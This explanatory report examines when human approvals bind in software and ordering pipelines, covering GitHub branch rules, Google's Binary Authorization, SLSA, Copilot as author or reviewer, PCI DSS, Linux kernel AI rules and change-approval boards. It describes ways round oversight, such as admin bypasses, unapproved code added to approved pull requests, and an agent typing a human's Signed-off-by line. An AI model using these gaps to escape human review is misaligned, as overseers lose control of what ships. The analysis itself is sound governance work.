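# Where human sign-off binds in automated design-to-deployment pipelines

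## What is a human sign-off, and when does it bind?

A human sign-off is a recorded decision by a named person that a change, a plan or a shipment may go ahead. Software companies collect sign-offs before new code reaches customers, and retailers collect them before they spend money on stock. In both industries, machines now do much of the work before and after the decision. A pipeline is the series of steps, mostly automated, that takes a change from design to use. In software, the automated part is called CI/CD (continuous integration and continuous delivery) and consists of programs that build, test and release each code change. AI systems now also write much of the code, so the approval may be one of the few steps that still needs a person.

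A gate is a point in the pipeline where work stops until some condition holds. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a book on operating AI systems that write software, distinguishes mechanical gates from attentional ones. A mechanical gate blocks an action until the system is in the right state, for example until a test has passed. It can fail by enforcing a rule that misses what matters. A sign-off is an attentional gate, which puts evidence in front of a person and requires a decision. It can fail when the person approves without looking at the evidence.

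### From an idea to a running system

Suppose an online shop wants to change how it calculates delivery charges. Someone drafts a design, and a manager or senior engineer may sign it off before any code is written. A developer then writes the code or assigns it to an agent, an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks using tools such as a command line. Depending on its settings, the agent may ask for permission before it runs a command or edits a file, so a person can approve many small steps before there is a finished change to review.

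The pull request comes next. It is a proposed code change that the author opens for review before it joins the shared code. In Google's account of its own engineering practice, the author usually uploads the change, then revises it in response to reviewers' comments until a reviewer marks it "looks good to me". Google requires three approvals, one from another engineer that the code is correct and understandable, one from an owner of that part of the codebase, and one from someone qualified in the style of the programming language. A single reviewer often gives all three. An author who has both ownership and the style qualification needs only the first approval, from another engineer.

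Some tests run before the review and some after it. AWS (2021), Amazon's cloud-computing business, described its typical pipeline in a submission to the US standards agency NIST. A team member reviews and approves the change, and merging it into the shared code starts the pipeline, which blocks unreviewed code from being deployed. The pipeline then compiles the code, tests it, and installs it in a series of trial environments, the last as close to the live system as the team can make it. The code review is normally the last manual approval, so AWS reviewers also judge whether the tests are sufficient, whether the monitoring would reveal a fault, and whether the team could safely undo the change.

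Other pipelines also require a person to approve the release. A reference design on the AWS News Blog holds each change after the trial environments until someone approves its move to production. AWS's *Automate the entire deployment process* treats such manual gates as optional exceptions and advises automating everything else. Google's *Release Engineering* lists creating and deploying a release among the operations that only certain people may perform, yet some Google teams "Push on Green", deploying every build that passes its tests. In more traditional organisations, a change-approval board, a committee outside the delivery team, may make the decision.

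The last step is a staged rollout, in which the new version goes first to a small share of machines or users and spreads only if measurements stay healthy. At AWS it starts on "one box", which typically serves at most a tenth of the requests in its area, and stays there for at least an hour. It then moves through groups of regions, pausing for at least twelve hours after the first group, and reaches all of them in four or five business days. If an alarm goes off, the deployment system restores the old version, often before the on-call engineer has started to look. People intervene only in exceptional cases. Developers can override a block on deployments to repair a serious fault, and an urgent change can move faster if very senior engineers have examined it.

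An order for more stock passes through a similar sequence. In the planning software that AWS's *Business workflow* describes, the design stage consists of setting lead times, sourcing schedules, and the criteria for automatic approval. The software then generates a plan of purchase requests, which is the equivalent of writing the code. It flags any product and site for which it lacks data, much as a failed test would, and a planner fills the gap. The software approves requests that meet the criteria and passes the rest to a planner, who may approve them, override them, or change the quantity and dates. The release stage sends approved requests to the purchasing system. SAP's *Replenishment Workbench* likewise shows staff the exceptions and the order proposals that the system could not release by itself.

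A reviewer sees every change in the AWS code pipeline, while in automated ordering a person may see only the escalations, the cases the system refers to someone instead of deciding automatically. Whoever set the approval criteria has in effect signed off all the other orders in advance. Automated ordering also has no real equivalent of the automatic rollback, because once a supplier has delivered the wrong pallets, somebody has to send them back.

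### Four conditions for a binding sign-off

Not all of these approvals protect against anything. As a working definition, a sign-off binds when four conditions hold:

1. No route avoids it.
2. The approver is independent of whoever made the change, and is free to refuse.
3. The approver catches a useful share of the bad changes.
4. A refusal stops the change or alters it.

Each condition can fail while the other three hold. A release manager may read carefully, answer to nobody on the team and be able to halt any deployment, while the company keeps a separate pipeline for urgent repairs. If developers in a hurry label ordinary changes as urgent, the bad ones never reach the manager. *Patterns for Designing CI/CD Workflows* (Sousa and Correia, 2026) calls such a pipeline a fast lane and acknowledges that it is in tension with the rule that a second person must review every change. AWS instead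 sends urgent changes through the same steps as other changes, but faster. A bypass can also be accidental. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* describes an approval queue that scripts could bypass because components were missing.

Independence can fail without leaving a trace in the record. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) describes a case in which one coding agent writes a change, a second agent reviews it, and the approval goes in through a developer's account. The second agent may find real faults, and the pipeline may enforce its verdict, but a second person has not necessarily decided anything. Separately, ordinary procedures can take away the freedom to refuse. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) gives the case of people who must file a report whenever they replace an automated system's decision with their own. If they doubt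 that they could justify doing so, they may let the system's decision stand.

A sign-off can fail the catch condition even when an engineer from another team must approve every change and their refusal cannot be overridden. For example, an engineer with forty requests waiting might approve each one after reading only its title. This is rubber-stamping, which means approving without an examination that could have led to refusal. Sousa and Correia attribute it to pressure to ship. Another cause is approval fatigue, the decline in a reviewer's scrutiny as requests accumulate. A diligent approver can also fail the catch condition if they cannot understand the change or see the systems it affects.

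Lastly, a warehouse planner may receive every large order and spot most of the mistaken ones, but if the planner rejects them at nine in the morning and the purchasing system sent them to suppliers at midnight, the rejection changes only a status on a screen. AWS's ordering workflow has a milder version of this problem. The next scheduled run of the plan clears the requests that a planner has corrected and fixed in place, and generates new ones, so the planner may have to repeat any correction that has not yet gone to purchasing. Whether a rejection stops the action is the easiest of the four conditions to check. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends rejecting an action in a contained test environment and watching whether it still executes by any path.

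Sterz and colleagues propose four conditions for effective oversight. The person needs the power to change the outcome, enough knowledge of the situation, control over their own actions, and intentions that fit the role. These conditions describe the person's position rather than their results, so they are a good place to look for the reason when a catch rate is low. Sterz and colleagues also treat effectiveness as a matter of degree, and "useful" in the definition above needs the same treatment. Stopping a quarter of the bad changes might be worth a great deal in a payment system but not worth a day's delay on an internal web page.

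### Why the approval rate cannot settle it

The definition depends on the catch rate, the share of bad changes that the reviewer stops. The approval rate, the share of all requests that the reviewer approves, is easy to read from a log, but even a rate of 97% doesn't show whether the reviewer is rubber-stamping.

Suppose 40 of 1,000 changes are bad. Reviewer A rejects 30 changes, all of them bad. Reviewer B also rejects 30, but picks them at random. Since 4% of all changes are bad, B rejects 1.2 bad changes on average.

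| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B (on average) |
|---|---|---|
| Approval rate | 97% | 97% |
| Bad changes rejected, of 40 | 30 | 1.2 |
| Catch rate | 75% | 3% |
| Good changes rejected, of 960 | 0 | 28.8 |
| Bad changes among the 970 approved | 10 (1.0%) | 38.8 (4.0%) |

A's review cuts the share of bad changes from 4% to about 1%, while B's leaves it at 4%. The company has still paid for B's review, which held up about 29 good changes.

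The algebra shows why the log cannot separate the two. Let *p* be the share of changes that are bad, *c* the catch rate, and *f* the share of good changes that the reviewer wrongly rejects. Then

approval rate = 1 − [*pc* + (1 − *p*)*f*].

Even if *p* is known, this equation has two unknowns. With *p* at 4% and an approval rate of 97%, the catch rate could be anything from zero to 75%. *More Effort or a Different Model?* (2026), a paper on AI code reviewers, therefore measures separately the share of wrong changes a reviewer accepts (1 − *c*) and the share of correct changes a reviewer rejects (*f*). Subtracting both from 1 gives Youden's J, which equals *c* − *f*. J is 0.75 for A and zero for B, as it is for anyone who rejects at random.

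The approval rate does limit the share of bad changes a reviewer can catch. If 4% of changes are bad, a reviewer who rejects 3% can catch at most three quarters of them, and one who rejects 0.1% can catch at most a fortieth. But the limit also depends on how many of the incoming changes are bad. A perfect reviewer of these 1,000 changes would approve 96%, only one point less than A and B, and if 10 changes were bad, a perfect reviewer would approve 99%.

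Revision during review also makes approval rates harder to interpret. In the process Google describes, a reviewer rarely needs to reject a change outright, because the author fixes it before the reviewer approves it. A log of final verdicts could therefore show 100% approval even if review had led authors to fix many bad changes. Measuring the catch rate requires information from outside the log, such as later failures traced to approved changes or faults planted on purpose.

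### What else a sign-off is for

A sign-off can still be useful if it catches few problems. DORA, a research programme on software delivery, says the main goals of change approval include satisfying regulators as well as reducing risk. Regulators often require separation of duties, which means nobody may approve their own change, and compliance managers need evidence that someone authorised each change. DORA also says change-approval boards still have a role in notifying teams, coordinating their work, and deciding trade-offs between business risk and speed.

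Code review also spreads knowledge. *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges of Modern Code Review*, a study of teams at Microsoft, lists knowledge transfer, team awareness and alternative solutions among the benefits of review. Google says that checking correctness is not the main benefit it gets from review, and it attaches more importance to whether other engineers will be able to understand the code later. It also says that authors take more care when they know a colleague will read their work. Catch rates don't measure this effect, because it improves changes before the reviewer sees them.

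A sign-off that catches few problems can still coordinate teams and teach people about the code, but it is hard to see how it makes anyone fairly answerable for the result. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* argues that if reviewers cannot see the relevant evidence or cannot stop the action, their sign-off legitimises the decision without making it safer, and blame moves to the people with the least control. Sterz and colleagues reach a compatible view from moral philosophy, where responsibility requires power over the outcome, knowledge, and control of one's own actions.

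The audit record's usefulness depends only partly on whether reviewers were attentive. Google archives a report of every change in a release, which helps engineers trace a fault even if the reviewers were inattentive. The record is less reliable than it appears as proof that a second person examined the change. Manji points out that a pull request approval on GitHub, a widely used code-hosting platform, consists of an account, a revision, a state and a time.

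## Which approvals does a software pipeline enforce, and whose approval counts?

On GitHub, a colleague's approval is only advice unless an administrator makes it a requirement. Without that requirement, anyone with write access to a repository (the store that holds a project's code and its history) can add code to the main version directly. Whether a code review is binding therefore depends first on the repository's settings, and several of the most important ones are off by default.

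### Approval before the merge

A repository holds its code in branches, which are parallel versions that developers can later merge. Companies often release from one main branch. To protect it, an administrator writes a branch protection rule. GitHub's *About protected branches* describes the settings that such a rule can contain, including these:

| Setting | Effect | Default |
|---|---|---|
| Required approvals | Changes enter the branch only through a pull request with a set number of approvals | Off |
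| Code-owner review | The designated owner of the affected code must approve | Off |
| Dismissal of stale approvals | New changes cancel earlier approvals | Off |
| Approval of the latest push | Someone other than the person who uploaded the latest changes must approve | Off |
| No bypassing | The rule applies to administrators too | Off |
| Block on force pushes and deletion | Nobody can overwrite the branch's history or delete the branch | On |

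Suppose Ana, a developer at the online shop, changes how the delivery charge works, and the shop requires one approval. She has to open a pull request instead of pushing her code straight to the main branch, and GitHub blocks the merge until Ben, or another colleague with write permission, approves. Ben can approve even if he knows nothing about pricing. If the shop has named a code owner for the pricing code and switched on code-owner review, that owner must approve as well.

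Ben can also choose "Request changes", which blocks the merge. But if he is unavailable, anyone with write permission can dismiss his review. That could include Ana, unless the shop has limited dismissal to particular people.

Suppose Ben approves a pull request and Ana then uploads another change to it. By default his approval stands, so she can merge code that he never saw. If the shop has turned on the dismissal of stale approvals, GitHub cancels Ben's approval as soon as the set of changes differs from the one he approved. On a large pull request, every reviewer may then have to approve again after each small correction. To avoid this, the shop can instead require only that somebody other than the last uploader approves the latest version. Earlier approvals then survive, so a database specialist's approval of the first version can still count towards the third, even if only a generalist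 has looked at the changes since. GitHub considers dismissal safer for teams that worry about "hijacking", in which someone adds unapproved content to an approved pull request.

The same rule can require automated tests to pass, but this requirement has loopholes too. GitHub accepts a skipped test as well as a successful one, and anyone with write permission can set a test's result by hand unless the administrator has specified which app must report it.

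The widest gap is that, by default, the restrictions don't apply to administrators or to anyone whose role includes permission to bypass them. An organization can extend the rule to these people. Even then, an administrator who can edit the rule can remove it, merge a change and restore it, so the protection depends on someone noticing.

A team can require another approval after the merge, just before deployment. On GitHub, the team assigns reviewers to an "environment", a named target such as the live system. The deployment job pauses until one of them approves, and only then receives that environment's passwords and keys. The approver may be looking at a version that combines several people's merged changes, so they can judge the timing of the release better than the correctness of each line. GitHub also has a similar-sounding branch setting that requires a successful deployment before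 the merge, for example to a trial environment, but it doesn't involve a person's judgement.

### Checks at the point of deployment

A branch rule controls what enters a branch, but not what runs on the company's servers. An engineer with access to those servers could build a program on a laptop from unreviewed code and run it there directly, or run a reviewed program with different settings. An approval attached to one deployment job also doesn't stop someone who has the credentials to deploy by another route.

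Google closes many of these routes with an automatic check called Binary Authorization for Borg. Borg is the system that starts and runs programs across Google's data centres. Google (2019) presented the check as a defence against insiders and other attackers, and Google's *Binary Authorization for Borg*, last updated in May 2024, explains how it works:

1. An engineer submits a change to the shared repository, after at least one other engineer has approved it.
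2. An isolated build system turns the code into a program and issues a signed certificate. The certificate describes the source code and the build settings, and contains a digital fingerprint of the program.
3. The team that owns the service writes a policy that sets out what may run under the service's identity. Any edit to the policy is itself a code change that needs review.
4. When someone asks Borg to start the program, Borg's central controller checks the request against the policy. By default, the program must be traceable to readable source code, the code must come from a specified place in the repository, and the settings must have gone through the same submission process.
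5. If the request passes, the program receives the credentials with which it proves its identity to other services. If it fails, Borg doesn't start the program, even if the person asking normally has the right to deploy.

The laptop build fails this check because it has no certificate from the build system. A program altered after the build no longer matches its fingerprint, and a setting typed in at the last moment was never submitted. An attacker who steals one engineer's account faces the same checks.

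A developer can override the check in an emergency by giving a written justification, and the system logs the code and notifies the service's owners and a central security team. Some services have permission to opt out of the block, and those without access to sensitive data may have a looser policy or none. Google uses other controls for work that doesn't suit review before deployment, such as iterative development of machine-learning code. A second process checks running programs at least once a day and catches those started under the emergency procedure, but it alerts their owners rather than stopping them.

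Binary Authorization relies on where the code came from, since Google says that submission "generally implies" a review. It also doesn't measure how carefully anyone reviewed the code. Relying on the code's origin works at Google because its main repository requires a second engineer's approval. At a company where administrators can merge their own changes, a check that verified only that code came from the main branch would let those changes through.

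A deployment check of that kind needs evidence about the merge itself. Google contributed ideas from its system to SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), an open specification for showing how software was made. Under SLSA's *Source* track, which covers how source code is handled, the hosting system issues a record for each new version, stating who changed it, when, and which controls were in force. Someone deciding whether to use the software can then refuse any version below a chosen level. A level applies only while its controls have operated without a gap. If an administrator switches a rule off for a few minutes and a change is made in that time, continuity is broken, and the organisation has to establish it again from a later version.

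The highest of the four levels requires two "trusted persons" to agree to every change to a protected branch. SLSA defines a trusted person as a human whom the organisation has authorised to propose and approve changes. The two may be the uploader and a reviewer, or two reviewers. They must agree to the final version, so the hijacked pull request would not qualify. An approval for one branch does not carry over to another. The hosting system must also show reviewers clearly what the change would do.

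This level requires the agreement of two humans, but it only recommends, with the word "should", that reviews cover at least the security-relevant properties of the code. A verifier can confirm from the records that two authorised accounts agreed to the final version, but not that either person read it.

### Who is the author when an agent writes the code?

All of these rules depend on being able to tell the author from the reviewer. Suppose Ana asks Copilot, GitHub's AI coding tool, to write the code for the new delivery charge, and Copilot opens the pull request. If Copilot counts as the author, Ana looks like an independent reviewer and could approve the change she asked for. She would then have controlled it from start to finish, although the record would show an author and a separate approver.

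GitHub doesn't allow this. According to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*, if a repository requires approvals, the approval of the person who asked for the work doesn't count towards the required number, and another reviewer must approve. GitHub in effect treats Ana as an author when it counts approvals. That seems right, because the rule protects against mistakes as well as fraud. If Ana has misunderstood the shop's pricing policy, Copilot may implement her misunderstanding, and she is the person least likely to notice.

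However, the rule has no effect in a repository that requires no approvals. It also covers only Copilot's pull requests, and Ana could use a different agent. If that agent works through her own account, the pull request is in her name and GitHub's ordinary ban on approving one's own pull request applies. If it works through a separate account, the hosting service may be unable to identify who gave the instructions. Ben can also become less independent during the review. GitHub lets a reviewer ask for revisions by mentioning Copilot in a comment, and if Ben has Copilot rewrite half of the change and then approves it, he is partly approving his own instructions.

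SLSA's two-person level is slightly stricter here than GitHub's rule. Copilot isn't a trusted person, so it can't be one of the two who agree. On a literal reading, two people must review a change that an agent uploads. Ana can be one of them, but only if she reviews the code as well as requesting it. GitHub's rule, with one required approval, guarantees only that someone other than Ana approved.

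SLSA also allows an organisation to exempt a "trusted robot" from review permanently. Its example is Dependabot, which proposes updates to the outside software a project uses. Such a robot must act in explicitly defined contexts, and no single person can have influence over its identity or code. A general coding agent fits this description badly because it writes whatever one developer asks for. But the definition refers to the robot's own code, not its instructions, so an organisation would have some grounds to argue that its agent qualifies.

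GitHub has a separate approval before any decision to merge. Repositories commonly run tests and other tasks through automated jobs called workflows, which may have access to passwords and other secrets. When Copilot uploads a change, GitHub treats Copilot like an outside contributor and holds the workflows until a person clicks "Approve and run workflows". GitHub advises that person to check any changes to the files that define the workflows especially closely.

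In March 2026, GitHub let administrators remove the manual approval required before Actions workflows run on Copilot coding agent's code. GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* explains that waiting for this approval protects secrets but delays the test results that would show whether the code works. The approval is still required by default. Skipping it doesn't remove any approval that the branch requires before a merge, but merge approval can't fully replace it. If a change contains a workflow that sends a password to an outsider, the harm happens when the workflow runs, so rejecting the pull request later doesn't prevent it.

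Copilot can also act as the reviewer. In September 2026, GitHub began a public preview in which each Copilot code review assesses whether the pull request is ready to approve. The assessment alone doesn't count towards the merge requirements, but GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* describes an option, off by default, that lets Copilot submit an approval that does. An enterprise administrator can keep the option off everywhere or let each organisation decide, and an organisation can leave the decision to individual repositories. Repository administrators can also limit Copilot to certain files, so the shop might let it approve changes to help pages but not to the payment code. If anyone uploads new changes, GitHub cancels Copilot's approval.

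Once this is switched on, Copilot's approval can meet a one-approval requirement for Ana's own code, which previously needed another person's approval. A team that requires two approvals would still need one from a person. A change approved only by Ana and Copilot could not reach SLSA's highest level by the ordinary route, because only one of them is human.

With Copilot's default settings, a person must approve before workflows run on Copilot's changes, and Copilot's own review doesn't count towards approving a merge. But a repository with default settings might not require anyone to approve the merge itself. No setting controls how carefully people examine AI-written code when they have to approve it.

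### Rules from auditors, card companies and the Linux kernel

Companies adopt some of these requirements because of legal obligations. The US Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires managers of listed companies to assess their internal controls over financial reporting. The Act has no specific rule on code review, but a programmer who could change accounting software without anyone else's approval could falsify the accounts. Separation of duties is therefore a natural control for these systems, and companies need evidence for auditors that it works.

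Automated checks can supply much of that evidence. Google's financial reporting systems must comply with the Act, and its staff used to check compliance by hand, with some software support. Binary Authorization automated many of these checks, which let the compliance team cover more services. The automation replaced the people who checked that the control had operated, but an engineer still reviews the code.

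Separation of duties was designed for employees, whom a company can discipline and an auditor can interview. The rule doesn't by itself settle whether an AI can be the approver, and it doesn't require the approver to examine a change carefully. Even if a reviewer approves everything unread, no one person can change the ledger entirely alone, and a fraudster has to risk the reviewer looking. But the rule doesn't guarantee that the reviewer will catch any bad changes.

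The payment-card industry's security standard, PCI DSS, is more specific. It applies to businesses that handle card data. Requirement 6.2.3.1, as reproduced by WithPCI, a website that republishes the standard, applies if a business manually reviews its own software before release. The reviewer must be someone other than the author and must know about review techniques and secure coding. Management must also review and approve the change. The Art of Service's *PCI DSS 4.0 6.2.3.1* explains that "management" can include a person with formal responsibility for release control, provided that they are neither the author nor the reviewer. A manual review can therefore involve three people: the author, the reviewer and the manager who approves the change.

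The "if" exempts a business that reviews its code automatically from this requirement, so PCI DSS doesn't require a human reviewer in every case. Stanford University's *Custom Application Code Change Reviews Policy*, written for an earlier numbering of the standard, likewise allows manual or automatic review. Even for manual reviews, the wording doesn't settle the question about Ana. If the "originating code author" is Copilot, a literal reader could accept Ana as the independent reviewer, which would defeat the purpose of the rule.

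PCI DSS does require an examination. A business may meet many of the standard's requirements in its own way if it achieves a stated objective, which here is that the manual review "cannot be bypassed and is effective at discovering security vulnerabilities". This comes close to two of the four conditions for a binding sign-off, that it can't be avoided and that it catches bad changes. But according to WithPCI, the assessor only examines evidence of changes to verify that the required reviews took place. Completed approvals could satisfy that test without showing that the reviewers would have found a vulnerability. An assessor who tested the objective itself would ask for other evidence, such as the vulnerabilities that reviewers had found, or the result of planting one.

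The Linux kernel has the most explicit rule about human sign-off. Every contribution needs a "Signed-off-by" line from a contributor. The line certifies the Developer Certificate of Origin, a statement that the contributor has the right to submit the code under the project's licence. The kernel's *AI Coding Assistants* forbids AI agents to add this line because only humans can legally certify the statement. The human submitter must review all the AI-generated code, check the licences, add their own line and take full responsibility. When an assistant finds and fixes a bug, it must leave the result for a person to review and never send anything itself.

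Despite its name, a Signed-off-by line is not an independent approval. The author adds one, and so does a maintainer who passes the change on. Reviewers add a different line, "Reviewed-by". A change to the AI policy itself, posted in July 2026 by Corbet and Brauner (2026), in *[PATCH] coding-assistants*, has Brauner's Signed-off-by line as author, Reviewed-by lines from three colleagues, and a final Signed-off-by line from Corbet, who submitted it. The policy requires a human to examine the code, but the Signed-off-by line, which only humans may add, certifies only the code's origin.

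Kernel developers have found that a line of text guarantees little. At their 2025 summit they agreed that a human must be accountable for each contribution and that contributors should disclose their use of tools. According to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026), the developer Sasha Levin promised to write this down but did not commit to enforcing it. The resulting policy asked contributors to add an "Assisted-by" line naming the AI model. Corbet and Brauner's change shortened the line to "Assisted-by: LLM", partly because model names gave companies free advertising. Corbet said that at least one maintainer was deleting such lines before accepting contributions.

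By October 2026, the line disclosing AI use had become nearly useless. Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026) reported that it appeared on about 10% of 18,533 changes to Linux 7.3, although developers believed that AI use was much more common. Some contributors didn't know about the requirement, and others left the line out on purpose. Later that month, the developers removed the requirement from the documentation and from the tool that checks contributions, according to Antipov's *Linux перестанет спрашивать, писал ли код ИИ. Главное, чтобы разработчик понимал результат* (2026). They still recommend that contributors describe substantial AI help in their own words.

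The ban on AI signatures has a similar weakness. An agent working on a developer's computer can type a Signed-off-by line as easily as the developer can, and a maintainer can't tell from the line which of them did. The maintainer can, however, ask the contributor questions. The Linux kernel's *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content* apply when a tool, rather than a person who signed off, created a meaningful part of a contribution. They require contributors to understand everything they submit and be prepared to respond to review comments. If contributors can't explain the code, Antipov notes, a maintainer may reject it without a detailed review. Questioning contributors tests their understanding better than a signature does, but it takes the maintainer's time, and a contributor could still ask an AI to draft the answers.

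## Do change-approval boards stop bad changes?

Banks and other large organisations often require a change-approval board (also called a change advisory board) to approve a change after it has passed code review and tests.

The board usually works from a change ticket, a formal written proposal, rather than from the code. At the investment bank Morgan Stanley, the ticket came to include eight questions about risk for the person proposing the change to answer. In *Automated Change Management*, Paul (2022), a former developer who helped to replace this process, recalls that developers made so many changes that they gave the same answers every time. Paul also had to join a call at 2 pm every day to describe the next day's changes to someone who would "only just say yes every time". *The New Change Management*, from the research firm Forrester, describes the classic board as a large face-to-face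 meeting every two weeks.

A board can refuse to authorise a change or reschedule it. By then the developers have normally finished the work, so a refusal means delay and perhaps more testing. A refusal stops the change only if nobody can deploy without an approved ticket. Boards are usually more independent than a colleague who reviews the code, but they may know less about it. DORA warns that people so far removed from a change might not understand its implications.

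### Which changes go to the board

Companies sort changes into types so the board doesn't have to consider them all. The definitions below come from *Implementing Technology Change* (2021), a review by the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms. The examples are written as if the online shop had a board.

- A **standard change** is common and low-risk, follows a set procedure, and has approval in advance. Renewing the website's security certificate might be one.
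- A **normal change** goes through the complete process. The new delivery charge would be one.
- An **emergency change** has to go live as soon as possible, for example to end an outage, and gets a faster review. That also makes the label a tempting way past the board.

The FCA also calls any high-risk or high-impact change a "major change." These changes usually need approval from both management and the board. Replacing the shop's payment database would be a major change.

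### What the FCA found in a million changes

The FCA collected figures from 23 banks, insurers and other financial firms, which together made more than a million changes to live systems in 2019. Boards approved over 90% of the major changes they reviewed, and at some firms the board rejected no changes all year.

The FCA also counted the incidents that changes caused. An incident is an unplanned interruption to an IT service or a drop in its quality.

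| Type of change | Number in 2019 | Share that led to an incident |
|---|---|---|
| Major | Nearly 68,000 | 3.8% (2,600 incidents) |
| Emergency | Over 33,000 | 1.5% |
| All | Over 1 million | 1.6% |

These rates are approximate because the FCA reports a total of just over 13,767 incidents in its main text but nearly 20,000 in its description of the method.

Based on the approval figures, the FCA questions how well boards work as a check. It suggests that many of them play more of a "flight control" role, coordinating changes without inspecting them.

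Boards review the hard cases, so the table doesn't show that board review is useless, even though major changes fail more than twice as often as the average. People from the firms told the FCA that major changes fail more because they are complex and can't be broken into smaller parts. Without a board, the failure rate for major changes might have been 3.8% or far higher.

Emergency changes had a quicker review and caused no more recorded incidents than average, which seems to be stronger evidence against the boards. But the FCA points out that an incident is often already open when an emergency change goes in. If the change makes things worse, staff may not record a second incident.

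One FCA result favours formal control. Firms whose governance arrangements for technology change were more than a year old had proportionally fewer incidents than firms with newer arrangements. But governance covers much more than the board, and the cause could run the other way, because a firm is likely to rewrite its rules after a serious outage. The FCA didn't report the most helpful comparison, between firms with boards and firms without them.

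### What would the rejected changes have done?

A board's high approval rate doesn't show how many bad changes it catches, just as the 97% approval rates of the two reviewers didn't show how many each caught. Incident records don't show this either, because a rejected change never runs, so nobody observes whether it would have failed.

Suppose a board considers 1,000 major changes and approves 920. Of these, 35 cause incidents, which matches the FCA's 3.8%. What the board achieved depends on the other 80:

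| Rejected changes that would have caused an incident | Incident rate without the board | Board's catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| 80 of 80 | 11.5% | 70% |
| 20 of 80 | 5.5% | 36% |
| 3 of 80 (about the same rate as approved changes) | 3.8% | 8% |

All three rows would produce the same approval rate and incident records, even though the board is one of the firm's most valuable controls in the first row and no better than random selection in the last.

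A board that never rejected a change is easier to judge, because it stopped no bad changes that way. It may still have prevented some failures by asking for a better rollback plan or by moving two risky changes to different nights, but those changes are counted as approvals.

A firm could learn more by running rejected changes in a test environment, although some faults appear only in the live system. Deploying a random sample of rejected changes to real customers would give a clearer answer, but a bank would be unlikely to agree to that.

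### What DORA's surveys found

DORA's surveys, unlike the FCA's figures, can compare organisations that rely heavily on external approval with those that don't. Their finding on external approval first appeared in Puppet Labs' *2014 State of DevOps Report*, to which researchers who later wrote DORA's reports contributed. More than 9,200 people answered the survey for that report in December 2013. Teams that needed external approval to deploy delivered changes much more slowly, and the requirement had a "negligible effect" on the number that failed. *Accelerate*, a 2018 book by Forsgren, Humble and Kim based on this line of research, concluded that external approval was "worse than having no change approval process at all".

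DORA's *Accelerate State of DevOps 2019* tested the idea again with almost 1,000 respondents, who rated how strongly they agreed with statements about their organisation. DORA's *Survey Questions* gives examples of such statements, including that an external body must approve production changes and that a senior manager must approve all significant changes. Respondents whose organisations required this kind of approval were 2.6 times more likely to be "low performers", the group with the slowest delivery and recovery and the most failures. DORA looked for a link between formal approval and lower failure rates and found no evidence of one.

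The result on speed is convincing, but it is partly true by definition, because the time a change takes to reach users includes the wait for approval. The result on failures is weaker than its fame suggests, for several reasons.

DORA's 2019 report groups failure rates into six coarse bands, the lowest of which runs from 0% to 15%. Every incident rate in the FCA's figures and every rate in the example above falls inside that band, so a board could cut failures from 11.5% to 3.8% without changing the organisation's band. In the 2014 survey, the failure rate didn't correlate strongly with any specific practice, including automated testing. If a survey can't detect the benefit of testing, its failure to detect a benefit from boards isn't strong evidence against them.

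The surveys are also correlational. In each, respondents reported both their practices and their results at a single point in time. DORA recruited respondents through mailing lists, social media and word of mouth, and acknowledges that its sample is probably limited to organisations familiar with DevOps. It accounted for industry, company size and years of experience, but none of these measures how much damage a failed change would do. A company running fragile old systems has good reason to set up a board, and would have more failures than other companies even without one.

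Failures can also lead to more approvals. Paul says Morgan Stanley started with one or two approvals and added others after incidents, and that each added approver "stayed forevermore". A survey would show a company like this as having many approvals and a history of failures, whether or not the approvals helped.

However, boards could plausibly cause failures. If approval takes days, teams save up their changes and release them together, and a large release is riskier and harder to diagnose. DORA says its 2019 data supported this explanation. Paul saw teams at Morgan Stanley bundle changes into larger releases and push them to the weekend. The FCA found that firms with smaller, more frequent releases had better results. Firms that described more of their work as DevOps had a slightly higher failure rate, but the FCA considered its sample too small to draw a firm conclusion about DevOps.

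### Have later surveys repeated the result?

Puppet and CircleCI's *2020 State of DevOps Report*, a separate survey of about 2,400 people, reached a similar conclusion. It classed approval as "orthodox" if it involved features such as a committee, several levels of management and fixed times for making changes. Firms with highly orthodox approval were nine times more likely to have a very inefficient process. But the survey's criteria for an efficient process included needing only one approval and waiting less than two weeks, so the finding is close to circular.

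In Puppet and CircleCI's survey, people at firms that combined heavy approval with heavy automation said that rubber-stamping was common and that teams regularly bypassed the process without consequences. They also reported lower success in making changes. Yet they were more confident in their process than any other group, and more confident that it reduced risk. Puppet and CircleCI suggest that people who put a lot of effort and paperwork into something tend to believe it has improved matters. This is a reason to be careful with any survey that asks people whether their approvals work.

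DORA's current guidance still relies on the result from the 2019 report, and DORA's leader, Nathen Harvey, also cites that report in Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking*. The recommendation is therefore older than the AI agents that now write much of the code.

Forrester's research also found no correlation between sending every change to a board and availability, business results or the failure rate. Several surveys have examined external approval, and none found a benefit. That makes a large benefit unlikely, but the surveys could easily have missed a modest one.

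### The case for keeping a board

Forrester defends change management but criticises the traditional board. In its view, the DORA research tests whether approval should be central or local, not whether companies need a change process. It considers coordination, risk reduction and an audit trail legitimate aims even when a company adopts faster methods. It also found a strong correlation between effective change management and system availability, though this may be because companies whose systems rarely fail are more inclined to call their process effective.

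Coordination is the best argument for a board. Firms in every sector told the FCA that the most consistent risk factor in a project was its dependence on other projects. A reviewer who reads one pull request may not know that another team plans to move the same database that evening. A board that sees both changes can schedule them apart, which is useful even if it approves every change. But the board only needs to know about changes to coordinate them, so they don't all have to wait for its permission. It also can't coordinate changes it doesn't know about, and most firms in the FCA's review didn't effectively track changes made by their suppliers.

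The audit argument is weaker now that the pipeline records who approved what and which tests ran. Forrester considers these records far more rigorous than anything a manual process could produce. But they can be awkward to use. Morgan Stanley's records were spread over several tools, and Paul admitted it was still hard to give auditors a simple picture of a change from start to finish.

A board might also deter poor proposals, just as developers take more care when they know a colleague will read their code. This is plausible if the board asks hard questions, but much less so if it approves everything, because developers soon learn to expect approval.

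### Peer review and a risk score at Morgan Stanley

DORA recommends moving approval to a colleague who reviews the code during development, with automated tests and monitoring to catch what the colleague misses. Morgan Stanley adopted a version of this and added an automated risk score.

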